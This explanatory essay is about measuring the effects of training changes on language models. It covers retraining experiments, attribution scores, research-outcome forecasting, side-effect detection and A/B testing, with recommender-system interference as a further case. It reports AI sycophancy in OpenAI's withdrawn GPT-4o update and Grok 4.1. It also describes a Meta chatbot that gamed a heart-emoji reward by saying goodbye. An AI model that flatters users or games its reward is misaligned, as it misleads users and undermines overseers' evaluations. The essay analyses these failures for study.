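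To check whether the ten experiments interfered with each other, the researchers used a test that needed less compute. For each experiment, they briefly trained a partly trained checkpoint on that experiment's data, at about 1% of the total, and measured the outcomes of all ten. A change in another experiment's outcome would indicate interference. To confirm that the test could detect interference, they applied it to benchmarks they expected to overlap, and training on the answers to ARC Easy raised accuracy on ARC Challenge by 6.2 points. They found no significant interference between the ten experiments, although the test was unsuitable for one of them, which studied memorisation.

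Brief training from one checkpoint could miss an interaction that builds up over a full run. Bordt and Pawelczyk also warn against combining experiments that affect similar behaviour or change a large share of the data. This rules out many changes developers care about, such as a new quality filter for the whole corpus. Ten experiments combined in one run also share a single seed.

### Scoring predictions about missing data

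Researchers in data attribution try to predict how a model would have behaved if some of its training examples had been missing. Their usual yardstick, the linear datamodeling score, takes its ground truth from retraining:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, for example by dropping a different 1% each time.
2. Train a model on each subset and record an output, such as the loss on one test question.
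3. Use the attribution method to predict each of these outputs without retraining.
4. Rank the subsets by predicted output and by actual output, and calculate the Spearman correlation between the two rankings.
5. Repeat the calculation for other test questions and average the results.

For n subsets without ties, the correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/[n(n² − 1)], where d is the difference between a subset's two ranks. Suppose the predicted losses for four subsets are 2.10, 2.13, 2.15 and 2.20, and the actual losses are 2.31, 2.38, 2.35 and 2.44. Only the middle two are in the wrong order, so Σd² = 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Every prediction is at least 0.2 too low, but this doesn't affect the correlation, which depends only on the order.

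The score came from work on datamodels, which Andrew Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022. They trained models on many random subsets of the data and fitted a simple function that predicts a model's output from which examples were in its training set. In 2023, Sung Min Park and colleagues published TRAK, which avoids most of the retraining by using gradients, the values used to adjust a model's weights during training. TRAK's predictions took much less computation but were only loosely related to the results of actual retraining.

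Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, came much closer. They give each training example a weight of 1 and calculate how fast the output would change if that weight changed slightly, which is the example's influence. The prediction for a smaller dataset is then

predicted output = output with all the data − sum of the influences of the dropped examples

Earlier methods approximated the influences for large neural networks. MAGIC calculates them exactly by working backwards through every step of training. When the researchers dropped random 1% subsets from the fine-tuning data of Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the older methods did no better than chance. On a small image classifier, MAGIC scored 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the next-best method. Its scores fell when the researchers dropped 20% of the data, because the formula assumes the effects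 of the missing examples add up.

*Bergson* (2026), which describes an open-source library for data attribution, replicates one of these tests. The library's developers retrained GPT-2, a small language model, 400 times and got scores for MAGIC and two other methods comparable to those first reported.

These scores depend on fixing the seed. If each retraining used a new seed, variation between runs would limit the score, just as noise limits the correlation between predictions and A/B results. If the seed noise had three times the standard deviation of the effects of dropping data, a perfect predictor would score only about 0.32. Ilyas and Engstrom fix the starting weights and data order, so they predict what one specific training run would have produced with different data. To predict a recipe effect, they would have to average over several seeds. Analysing each output also takes three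 to five times as much compute as training the model, although a developer who cares only about one number, such as average loss on a benchmark, needs to run the analysis only once.

Dropping random examples is also a much narrower intervention than most training changes, so the test provides little evidence about the accuracy of predictions for a new data source, and none for a new training objective.

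### Predicting which research idea will win

Language models can forecast the effects of a wider range of changes from a written description. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing methods from conference papers and tested whether models could predict which method would win on more benchmarks. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 older pairs and gave it access to earlier papers. It predicted correctly on 77% of 1,585 test pairs, each with at least one idea published after the model's training cutoff.

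Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 got about 52% of pairs right. Wen and colleagues counted a pair as wrong if the model changed its choice when the two ideas swapped places, so inconsistency may explain some of its errors. They also recruited 25 experts, whose majority votes were right on 48.9% of 45 pairs. The fine-tuned system was right on 64.4%, a difference of only seven pairs.

To rule out leakage, Wen and colleagues tested their prediction system on 35 unpublished ideas from an earlier study, about half from AI and half from human experts. Other researchers had spent an average of 103 hours implementing each idea. After ties were excluded, the system picked the winner between an idea and its baseline in 21 of 33 cases (63.6%). The 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 78%, so the result is consistent both with guessing and with the 77% on published pairs. If most of the new ideas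 lost to their baselines, always choosing the baseline might also have scored well.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) uses a larger dataset of 11,488 pairs built from public leaderboards. A fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters reached 77.1% on the main test, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. Wen and colleagues had compared only methods tested in the same paper, because data processing or settings can differ between papers. Leaderboards mix results from many papers, so some methods in the larger dataset may have won because of those differences. The main test set also covers the same years as the training set, so it tests forecasting less well than a split by date would.

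Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, come closest to predicting the effect of a training change. They carried out 2,653 experiments of their own, using about 172,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, and asked Claude Opus 5 to predict the size of the gain from changes it had not seen. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and measured gains, with and without records of earlier experiments in the same setting:

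| Setting | Records supplied | Changes predicted | Without records | With records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining a small language model | 320 | 160 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Pretraining a diffusion language model | 536 | 125 | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| Fine-tuning for mathematics | 180 | 100 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Reinforcement learning for code | 34 | 115 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Running a trained model faster | 457 | 98 | 0.54 | 0.88 |

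Records from other settings helped too. Across five pretraining settings, they raised the average correlation from 0.63 to 0.73, though in two of the five the improvement was within sampling error. But simply copying past results can fail. In one case, a variant of the Muon optimiser had mostly helped in other settings, so a method that relied on similar past experiments predicted a gain of 0.018 bits per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The new setting already used Muon, and the variant made the model worse by 0.036. Even without records, Claude predicted that the variant would make it worse by 0.035.

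Each record comes from a single run, so part of the prediction error is noise in the ground truth. When Wang and colleagues retrained the unmodified mathematics model 21 times, its scores had a standard deviation of 0.59 percentage points. If the modified models vary as much, a perfect predictor would still miss by about 0.47 points on average. Claude's average error with records was 0.91 points, so about half of it could be unavoidable.

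Predictions like these are already useful for choosing experiments. Scoring 16 candidates costs about $6, while a typical experiment in the study costs about $127. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) added a similar predictor to an AI research agent. The agent's average benchmark score rose from 0.684 to 0.711, and to 0.729 when the predictor could also run small pilot experiments.

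### Checking for side effects

All these experiments measure outcomes chosen in advance, but a training change can also alter behaviour that nobody thought to measure. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, use two stages to compare a model before and after a change. First, one language model reads about 20 pairs of responses to related prompts and writes a hypothesis about how the two versions differ. Then a second language model receives the hypothesis, along with responses to prompts that the first model did not see, and judges which version wrote each response.

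A hypothesis passes if it helps the second model tell the versions apart by more than chance would explain. The researchers test up to 135 hypotheses at once, so some would pass by luck. They adjust the threshold to keep the expected share of false discoveries among the passing hypotheses at or below 5%.

Pope and colleagues tried the method on three interventions. In the first, a version of Llama 3.1 trained on another model's reasoning differed widely from the original, and 108 of 135 hypotheses passed on prompts about personality and values. The second intervention changed ten facts directly in a model's weights. A standard yes-or-no test showed almost no change in behaviour, but Pope and colleagues found that the edited model brought up Albania and the Soviet Union where they were irrelevant. One of the edited facts concerned Albania's capital.

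In the third case, developers had tried to make a model forget Harry Potter. No hypothesis passed on the personality prompts, but about 10 of 50 passed on prompts that asked the model to complete factual text, where the altered model more often gave vague or incorrect answers. The side effects the method can find therefore depend on the prompts, and the researchers say the method may miss rare failures. A hypothesis that passes is a useful description of the difference, though some of its details may be wrong. The method also compares only one checkpoint with another, so a developer would need several training runs to show that a side effect comes from the training recipe rather than from one particular run.

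The same blind test could score forecasts. A forecaster would write down the expected side effects before training, and the second model would test them on new prompts.

### Whether small models forecast large ones

The main objection to retraining experiments is that they rarely include models as large as those in commercial products. DataDecide gives this objection some support. Predictions from its small models were wrong for about one pair of corpora in five, even though the target model took only about 50 times as much compute to train. The paper also reports that the performance curves of different corpora crossed frequently as models grew, though noise makes a real crossing hard to identify. A ranking at one size cannot show whether the curves will cross at a larger one. DataDecide's largest runs took about 7 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, whereas Meta's largest Llama 3 model, from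 2024, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵, more than 50,000 times as many.

Some effects don't appear in small models. Bordt and Pawelczyk added the same mathematics problems to the training data of models of four sizes, and only those with at least 546 million parameters learned to solve them. An experiment on their 179-million-parameter model alone would have suggested that the data was useless. Other effects appeared at every size. The trigger phrase worked even on the smallest model, and the gain from seeing benchmark answers grew with model size. Small models may therefore predict the direction of an effect better than its magnitude, provided they can do the task at all.

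An accuracy of 80% is still far better than guessing, and many of the mistakes probably involve corpora that are almost equally good. Wang and colleagues succeeded in moving between pretraining settings, but the models in all five settings were small, so their result does not answer the objection. A direct test would need pairs of large models, and ten independent pairs would take twenty large training runs. A method that is right 80% of the time would pick eight of the ten winners on average, while random guessing would pick at least eight about 5% of the time.

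### Comparison with A/B tests

| | A/B test | Retraining experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Main cost | Users' time, and the harm if one version is worse | Computing time, about 820,000 H100 hours for DataDecide |
| Size of model | The one the company serves | Usually 3 billion parameters or fewer |
| Runs per recipe | Usually one | Three to ten in careful studies, but often one |
| Prompts | Whatever users ask | Benchmarks and prompts that researchers choose |
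| Outcome | Clicks, renewals and other actions | Accuracy, loss or differences in the text |

A retraining experiment is better ground truth than an A/B test for a prediction that a training change will improve a capability, because it randomises or controls the training itself and measures the capability directly. However, it cannot check a prediction about renewals.

A company could make the prompts in a retraining experiment more realistic by replaying stored conversations through both sets of models. This works best for the first message, because the user's later messages were replies to a different model, and nobody knows what that user would have written to the new one.

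## A favourable A/B test and a withdrawn model at OpenAI

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, four days after starting to release it. The update had done well in an A/B test, but it made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them even when they were wrong. The test measured whether people liked the new model but did not measure sycophancy.

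### How OpenAI built and reviewed the update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates its models. Developers test many small adjustments to training separately, then combine them in one candidate model. They train the candidate to imitate good answers, then use reinforcement learning with several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the replies.

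The April candidate included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The company then reviewed the candidate in four ways:

- Offline evaluations scored its mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality.
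- Expert testers talked to it at length, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check".
- Safety evaluations looked mostly for harm by malicious users, and also covered high-stakes subjects such as suicide.
- A small A/B test compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between side-by-side replies, and usage patterns.

The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. No evaluation in the launch process tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems. The company gave more weight to the users' response than to the testers' doubts, and later described this as "the wrong call".

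*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many versions of the update and A/B tested the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. One version, known internally as HH, stood out. According to four employees, users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, objected that HH prolonged conversations too readily and praised users extravagantly.

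The two accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI writes that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy during hands-on testing, but three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss that problem.

OpenAI released HH to everyone on 24 and 25 April, and complaints began at once. Late on Sunday 27 April, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, GG, which took about a day. Chief executive Sam Altman acknowledged that GG was also too flattering. Going back further, however, would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

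### What the test got right

Users probably did like HH on average, as the test indicated. OpenAI has not published the number of users, the duration or the size of the effect, so outsiders cannot calculate how precise the result was. But even an accurate average does not rule out a public outcry. Suppose one user in a hundred found the flattery intolerable. A test arm of 10,000 users would include about 100 such people, and their ratings would hardly change the average. The 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week would include five million.

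The release may also have changed how people reacted to the praise. When ChatGPT tells a user in a small test that their idea is brilliant, the user has little reason to doubt it. After the release, people could see screenshots of ChatGPT praising other people's ideas, including a café that would serve soggy cereal. If those screenshots made the praise less welcome, users' reactions depended on which version other people had, a form of interference that a small test cannot reproduce. This is only a guess, since OpenAI has published no data on it.

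None of the test's metrics could distinguish flattery from help, because a thumbs-up or a return visit counts the same whether a correct answer or a compliment prompted it. The result was therefore sound evidence for a prediction that users would like HH, but no evidence for or against a prediction that its training would leave sycophancy unchanged.

### When the reward and the metric share a signal

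Using thumbs-up ratings in training made those ratings a worse check on the result. Suppose users approve of 60% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, and flattery adds 10 percentage points to both figures. A model that doesn't flatter and is right 70% of the time has an approval rate of 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 40 = 54%. A flattering model that is right 60% of the time has an approval rate of 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 50 = 62%. Training that rewards approval can therefore favour the less accurate model, and an A/B test that measures approval will favour it too.

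A gain in approval still shows that the training worked on new users, but it is not independent evidence of a better model, because the reward and the metric have the same flaw. Splitting users into two groups removes shared noise from a comparison of metrics, but it does not remove this bias, because both groups like flattery. Adding more users does not remove it either.

OpenAI's other metrics were not fully independent of training either. *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, a blog post by ziyunli, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that GPT-4o had learned from users' choices between pairs of replies, which ChatGPT collected millions of times a day. According to the report, prerelease versions trained heavily on such signals showed little improvement on internal tests of science or reasoning. Preferences between side-by-side replies were also one of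 the metrics in OpenAI's A/B tests, though the report covers GPT-4o in general, not just the April update.

Meta ran a more controlled experiment with its own chatbot. Han and colleagues, whose model predicted heart emojis so well, also used that model as a reward. They trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight on this reward, and then assigned users to them at random:

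| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one, so the chatbot learned to end conversations. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The third version sometimes said goodbye several times in a row to users who had typed gibberish, but it was the best of the three when judged by hearts alone. The researchers found the problem by reading replies and by scoring helpfulness with a separate reward model trained on expert annotators' preferences.

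This test gives clearer evidence about a training change than AdLlama's did because only one thing changed, although each version came from a single training run. The statistics slightly understate the uncertainty, because the researchers randomised users but treated each of the million or more prompts per arm as independent. If repeated prompts from the same people raised the variance by 20%, the p-value for the 9.7% gain would rise from 0.034 to 0.053, while the 28% gain would remain clearly significant.

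Users' liking for agreement extends beyond these two products. Sina's *《科学》重磅* (2026) summarises a study, published in *Science* in March 2026, of people who asked AI for advice about personal relationships. Sycophantic answers left them more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise. They also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again, so approval and return visits would both have counted in its favour in an A/B test.

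A later model from xAI also did well in a live test but scored worse on sycophancy. xAI reported that users preferred Grok 4.1 to its predecessor 64.78% of the time in blind comparisons on live traffic in November 2025. The *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes a separate measurement of sycophancy. Gizmodo gives the scores as 0.19 for the version that reasons before answering and 0.23 for the other, where lower is better. Grok 4 had scored 0.07. These results don't show that users preferred Grok 4.1 because it was more sycophantic, since much else had changed, but anyone who saw only the preference result would have missed the increase in sycophancy.

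### Changes that look harmless alone

OpenAI's early assessment was that each change in the April update had "looked beneficial individually" but that the changes may have caused sycophancy in combination. Effects that don't simply add up are called interactions, and they can arise from the balance of rewards. Suppose the primary reward takes 1 point off a flattering reply and each of three new signals adds 0.4. Flattery still loses points overall with one or two of the new signals, but it gains 0.2 with all three, so training starts to encourage it.

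The next example uses invented rates of sycophantic replies for three of the changes OpenAI named:

| Changes included | Sycophantic replies | Forecast from adding separate effects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 4% |
| Feedback reward | 5% | 5% |
| Memory | 4% | 4% |
| Fresher data | 4% | 4% |
| Feedback reward and memory | 9% | 5% |
| Feedback reward and fresher data | 6% | 5% |
| Memory and fresher data | 4% | 4% |
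| All three | 14% | 5% |

A developer who tested each change alone would forecast a rate of 5% for all three changes together, but the actual rate would be 14%. Testing the pairs as well would raise the forecast to 10%, because the feedback reward and memory together add 4 points beyond their separate effects, and the feedback reward and fresher data add 1. The last 4 points appear only when all three changes are present.

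Measuring every interaction among three changes takes all eight combinations because there are eight unknowns: the starting rate, three separate effects, three interactions between pairs and one among all three. Each combination supplies one equation. The first seven rows alone would be equally consistent with a final rate of 10% or 14%. Ten changes would need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations.

Each combination also needs its own training run, and results vary randomly between runs. The three-way interaction is calculated from all eight results, so with one run each its standard error is √8, or 2.8, times the standard deviation between runs. That is twice the standard error of a comparison between two runs, and matching that precision would take 32 runs. Bordt and Pawelczyk avoided the extra runs by combining only changes that were unlikely to interact, but OpenAI's changes all affected how ChatGPT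 responded to users.

The Times reported a simpler explanation, that OpenAI had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Both explanations can be true. In the table, removing the feedback reward from the full package lowers the rate from 14% to 4%, which suggests that the reward caused the package's entire 10-point increase, but on its own the reward adds only 1 point. Removing memory lowers the rate by 8 points, and removing the fresher data lowers it by 5. The three reductions total 23 points, more than the package added, so there is no unique way to divide the increase among the changes. OpenAI has not published such a breakdown of the real update.

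Interactions between changes make it harder to predict what a package will do from separate tests of its parts. They did not undermine the A/B test, because its users got the complete package.

### Two weeks or two months

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Longer tests are expensive, so companies often use an early measure as a surrogate for the long-term outcome.

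Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, checked how often this changes the decision at Netflix. They took 1,098 arms from 200 tests of personalisation algorithms. The long-term outcome was a user's average daily value of some metric over 63 days. The surrogate was a prediction of that average from the first 14 days:

predicted average = β₀ + β₁ × (day 1) + … + β₁₄ × (day 14)

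The researchers estimated the weights β from the same users' behaviour before the test, or from another test in the same product area. They then compared the arms' predicted averages and checked whether the conclusion matched the one from 63 days of data.

The two agreed about 95% of the time. Of the arms that a company would have launched based on the surrogate, 79% also had a significant positive effect over 63 days. These were 65% of all the arms with such an effect. None of the arms chosen this way turned out to be significantly harmful. Zhang and colleagues argue that shorter tests are worth the missed improvements, because a company would need only about 53% more tests to find the same number of improvements if each test lasted two weeks, and it could run up to four times as many tests.

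The 95% agreement is less impressive than it sounds because about 79% of the 63-day results were not statistically significant, so a rule that always predicted "no significant effect" would have agreed with about 79% of them. The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. Of the surrogate's results, 86.5% were not significant, so the two methods must have disagreed in at least 7.5% of cases, which is more than the 5% implied by 95% agreement.

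The surrogate also had an advantage in predicting the 63-day average, because the first 14 days make up 22% of that average and both measurements come from the same users, so they share chance errors. Sixty-three days is not very long for a subscription service, and the study covers only one kind of product change. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes a newer surrogate that Netflix chose with the help of 123 past tests and had since computed for 257.

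Other companies' experience is similar. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) summarises a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities. The participants largely agreed that an effect rarely changes sign between the short and the long run. They also agreed that public evidence on this is scarce, partly because long experiments are expensive. Companies tend to stop ordinary tests early when the effects are very large, so the long experiments may not be typical.

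Of the exceptions they listed, content quality is the closest to flattery. Facebook left some signals of quality out of its ranking for a random group of users, which let through more clickbait. After one month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos and lost 0.5% of watch time in three weeks, then gained watch time within three months. Flattery could also increase use at first and reduce it later if people tire of it, but nobody has published a long A/B test that would settle this.

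Sigerson and colleagues note that chatbot makers may face the same problem when they adjust a model or its system prompt. They could not just reuse Netflix's weights, because surrogates tend to work only for experiments of the same kind. If sycophancy keeps people coming back, even a perfect surrogate for retention would not have helped OpenAI detect the problem with HH. A longer test would help only if users eventually tired of the flattery and left.

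### Selection for retention

A company that launches only the versions with the best return rates will, over many updates, select for whatever brings people back, even if no training reward is based on retention. Suppose the company picks the best of five candidates each time, and sycophancy has a correlation of 0.3 with the measured return rate. The best of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean return rate, so each choice raises sycophancy by about 0.3 × 1.16 = 0.35 standard deviations. If every update starts from the last winner and the candidates keep varying as much, five updates raise it by about 1.7 standard deviations. This selection pressure is weak compared with training, but it always acts in the same direction.

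OpenAI has a commercial incentive to keep users coming back. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure at the company by April 2025. In October, the head of ChatGPT circulated a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI says people return because ChatGPT is useful. That must often be true, but we can't tell how often from the return rate alone.

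This is an argument against using retention as the only criterion, not against A/B testing. A company can add guardrail metrics, which block a launch if they worsen by more than a set amount, however good the main result is. It can also audit behaviour in the same test by having people or another model judge a random sample of replies from each arm, without knowing which arm they came from. Random assignment makes this comparison as fair as the comparison of return rates.

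Such an audit can be small when the behaviour is common. If 5% of replies are sycophantic in one arm and 10% in the other, about 430 replies per arm, each from a different user, give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Rare harms require much larger samples. OpenAI estimated after GPT-5's release that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Detecting a doubling of that rate would take about 34,000 users per arm, and detecting a 20% increase would take more than 600,000.

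OpenAI ran an audit of this kind for GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that in early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common than with the latest GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users. On a fixed set of stored conversations, the sycophancy score had fallen 64%, from 0.145 to 0.052. The offline result was close to the live one, though this is a single comparison. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in GPT-5's training. If the same grader supplied the reward and the evaluation, the model may have learned to avoid only the kinds of flattery that the grader detects, so human judges would be a useful check.

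An audit also has to check the subjects where sycophancy is more common. The software developer Simon Willison quotes a 2026 study by Anthropic, whose classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. A model could get much worse on those two subjects without much effect on an average across all conversations.

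A guardrail still covers only behaviour that somebody thought of in advance. Sycophancy was foreseeable, since OpenAI had discussed it before April and Anthropic had built an evaluation for it in 2022. For less obvious changes, a company could apply Pope and colleagues' method to the two arms, in which one language model generates hypotheses about how their replies differ and another tests them blind. The expert testers' feeling that HH was off could have been the first hypothesis.

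### What OpenAI has changed

After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy evaluations to its launch process. It promised to treat behaviour problems, including hallucination, deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its A/B tests and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model before release. Volunteers can describe what bothers them, but they choose to take part, so their ratings cannot replace a randomised comparison. The company has since tried to forecast a new model's behaviour by simulating its deployment.

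GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was the first major model released after these promises. In October, OpenAI updated it with advice from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update reduced unsatisfactory replies in sensitive conversations by 65–80%.

Some users found GPT-5 cold and wanted GPT-4o back. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI took their preference for GPT-4o's warmth into account in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and let users set the chatbot's tone and enthusiasm. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, according to Sources' *OpenAI’s 4o Valentine’s breakup*, despite protests from people who had grown attached to it. The tone settings make later A/B tests harder to interpret, because users in the same arm may be talking to noticeably different versions of the model.

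## Two arms that train on the same data, in recommender systems and at Cursor

A/B tests assume no interference between users, but this assumption can fail if the two models keep learning during the test. A recommender system, which chooses videos, posts or products for each user, retrains continually on what users have just done. Companies usually train both models on the pooled records from both arms, which *BAFF* (Oh, Youn and colleagues, 2026) describes as standard practice. Each model then learns partly from the other model's users, so neither behaves as it would if everyone had it. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) calls the resulting error symbiosis bias. It could also affect language models that train continuously on user feedback, such as those of the code-editor company Cursor.

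### How the other arm's data changes the result

Brennan and colleagues propose a simple model of a user's outcome. Without a term for the number of items on offer, it is

Y = β(own arm) + average of γ(own arm, other user's arm)

β is what the algorithm achieves without other users' data, and γ is what it gains from that data. The average covers the other users, and the full model gives more weight to those with similar tastes.

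Suppose a new algorithm recommends more recent videos than the old one, so its users' clicks show which recent videos are good. Both algorithms have the same β. The gains from other users' data, in minutes of viewing per day, are:

| | Data from users of the old algorithm | Data from users of the new algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Old algorithm | γ00 = 1 | γ01 = 3 |
| New algorithm | γ10 = 2 | γ11 = 4 |

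If everyone moves from the old algorithm to the new one, the gain rises from 1 minute to 4, so a full rollout adds 3 minutes. In a 50:50 test, each algorithm trains on equal amounts of data from both arms. Users of the new algorithm gain (4 + 2)/2 = 3 minutes and users of the old one gain (1 + 3)/2 = 2, so the measured effect is only 1 minute. A correct prediction of 3 minutes would therefore seem three times too high.

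A different split would not help in this example. If a share p of users have the new algorithm, they gain 2 + 2p minutes and everyone else gains 1 + 2p, so the gap between the arms is always 1 minute. But the average gain over all users is 1 + 3p, which rises from 1 to 4 minutes as p goes from 0 to 1. A company that releases the algorithm in stages could therefore see the full effect in its overall average, provided nothing else changes viewing during the release.

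The bias can also go the other way. If the old algorithm produces the more useful data, the new one may look better in the test than it will after launch.

### Evidence from simulations and live tests

Brennan and colleagues simulated 100 users and 1,000 items over 100 periods, adding ten new items in each period so that there was always something to learn. They compared four algorithms in pairs. One was given every user's tastes, one recommended items at random, and two were collaborative filters, which find similar items or similar users. To measure how each algorithm performed alone, the researchers ran it in both arms.

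In the worst cases, the ordinary A/B test overstated the rate at which users took up items by nearly a factor of ten. The error often shrank as an algorithm's share of users grew, which suggests that the algorithm had benefited from the other algorithm's exploration. The benefit could be one-sided, since an algorithm that recommends at random doesn't learn from any data.

The researchers, most of them at Google, also looked for symbiosis bias in a live test on a recommender system with millions of users. They randomized by country, with a treatment share of 25%, and the treatment boosted recently published content. Before the test, viewers in some control countries had watched much the same content as viewers in the treated countries. During the test, they watched more recent content than viewers in control countries with less overlap. Among treated countries, overlap made almost no difference.

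This pattern would be expected if the shared system had learned from clicks in treated countries which new items to recommend elsewhere. The pattern does not prove this, because the company randomised the treatment but not the countries' tastes. A control country that shares a lot of content with others may also differ in language or in demand for new releases. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that their before-and-after comparison is not fully rigorous. The comparison also does not show how much the leakage distorted the estimated effect.

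Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, describe changes at the games platform Roblox that appeared more beneficial after launch than in A/B tests. A new thumbnail format had no significant effect in two tests before launch, but analyses after each launch found an improvement. Changes to the ranking algorithm had small benefits in tests and consistently larger ones after launch. One explanation is that the old version, which had most of the users, had shaped the training data. Another is that creators redesigned their thumbnails only once the new format was widespread, an effect that separating the training data would not have revealed. Zheng and Zhao give no effect sizes and do not explain how they measured the improvements after launch, when there may no longer have been a randomised control group.

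They suggest raising the new version's share of users in steps and checking whether the estimated effect grows. This is sensible, but it would have found nothing in the example above, where the gap is 1 minute at every share.

### Four ways to separate the arms

The next table applies Brennan and colleagues' formulas to the same example, assuming that 30% of the influence between users crosses cluster boundaries and that both algorithms benefit equally from a larger catalogue.

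| Design | Effect shown (true effect is 3) | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 50:50 test | 1 | No extra cost |
| Cluster randomisation | 2.4 | Larger standard error |
| Separate training data | 1.5 | Half the data for each model |
| Separate users and items | 1.5 | Half the data and half the catalogue |
| Weighted training | Depends on how similar the arms' data are | Two models, and a third to set the weights |

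Cluster randomisation puts people with similar tastes, or from the same country, into the same arm. Each algorithm then learns mostly from users in its own arm, and the bias in the example falls from 2 minutes to 0.6. But a test with a million users may have only a few thousand clusters, which raises the standard error. Brennan and colleagues estimate that it grows roughly with the square root of the number of users per cluster, so clusters of 100 would make it about ten times as large. The increase is smaller if people in the same cluster behave very differently.

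Training each model only on data from users in its own arm stops the leakage but leaves both models with less data. In the example, the new algorithm gains 4/2 = 2 minutes and the old one 1/2 = 0.5, so the test still understates the effect. The problem gets worse with unequal arms, because a model with 5% of users has far less training data than one with 95%. Some companies therefore compare two arms of equal size and leave all other users out of the analysis.

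The third design also divides the items, so that users in one arm see only half of the catalogue. It removed the most bias in the main simulation, and clustering removed the least. However, clustering did not create a bias in the opposite direction, which a shortage of data or items can do.

Weighted training keeps all the data but changes how much each record counts. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (Si, 2024) trains an extra model to estimate the probability that a record came from the treatment arm. Suppose each arm supplies half the records, and short videos make up 60% of the treatment arm's records and 40% of the control arm's. A short-video record then has a 60% chance of coming from the treatment arm, so its weight is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 when training the treatment model and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 when training the control model. Short videos are 50% of the pooled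 records, and the weights restore the 60% and 40% shares that each model would have trained on with only its own arm's data.

Si compared four approaches in 100 simulated A/B tests of 1.28 million users each. The errors below, in percentage points, are for the estimated effect on the share of short videos that people watched. The last column comes from A/A tests, which compare an algorithm with itself and should find a significant difference only about 5% of the time.

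| Training during the test | Average error | Standard deviation between tests | False alarms in A/A tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled data | 1.8 | 0.2 | 4% |
| No training (frozen models) | 1.1 | 0.1 | 6% |
| Separate data | −0.3 | 1.5 | 94% |
| Weighted data | 0.2 | 0.4 | 45% |

Training each arm on separate data almost removed the bias, but there were so many false alarms that the usual standard error must have been far too small. It accounts only for variation between users, but two copies of the same algorithm also become different models when they learn from different users. Meta compared one checkpoint per recipe, so its comparison has the same weakness as evidence about a training method. Weighted training did better but still gave too many false alarms, although the rate was only 9% for viewing time and 11% for completed videos.

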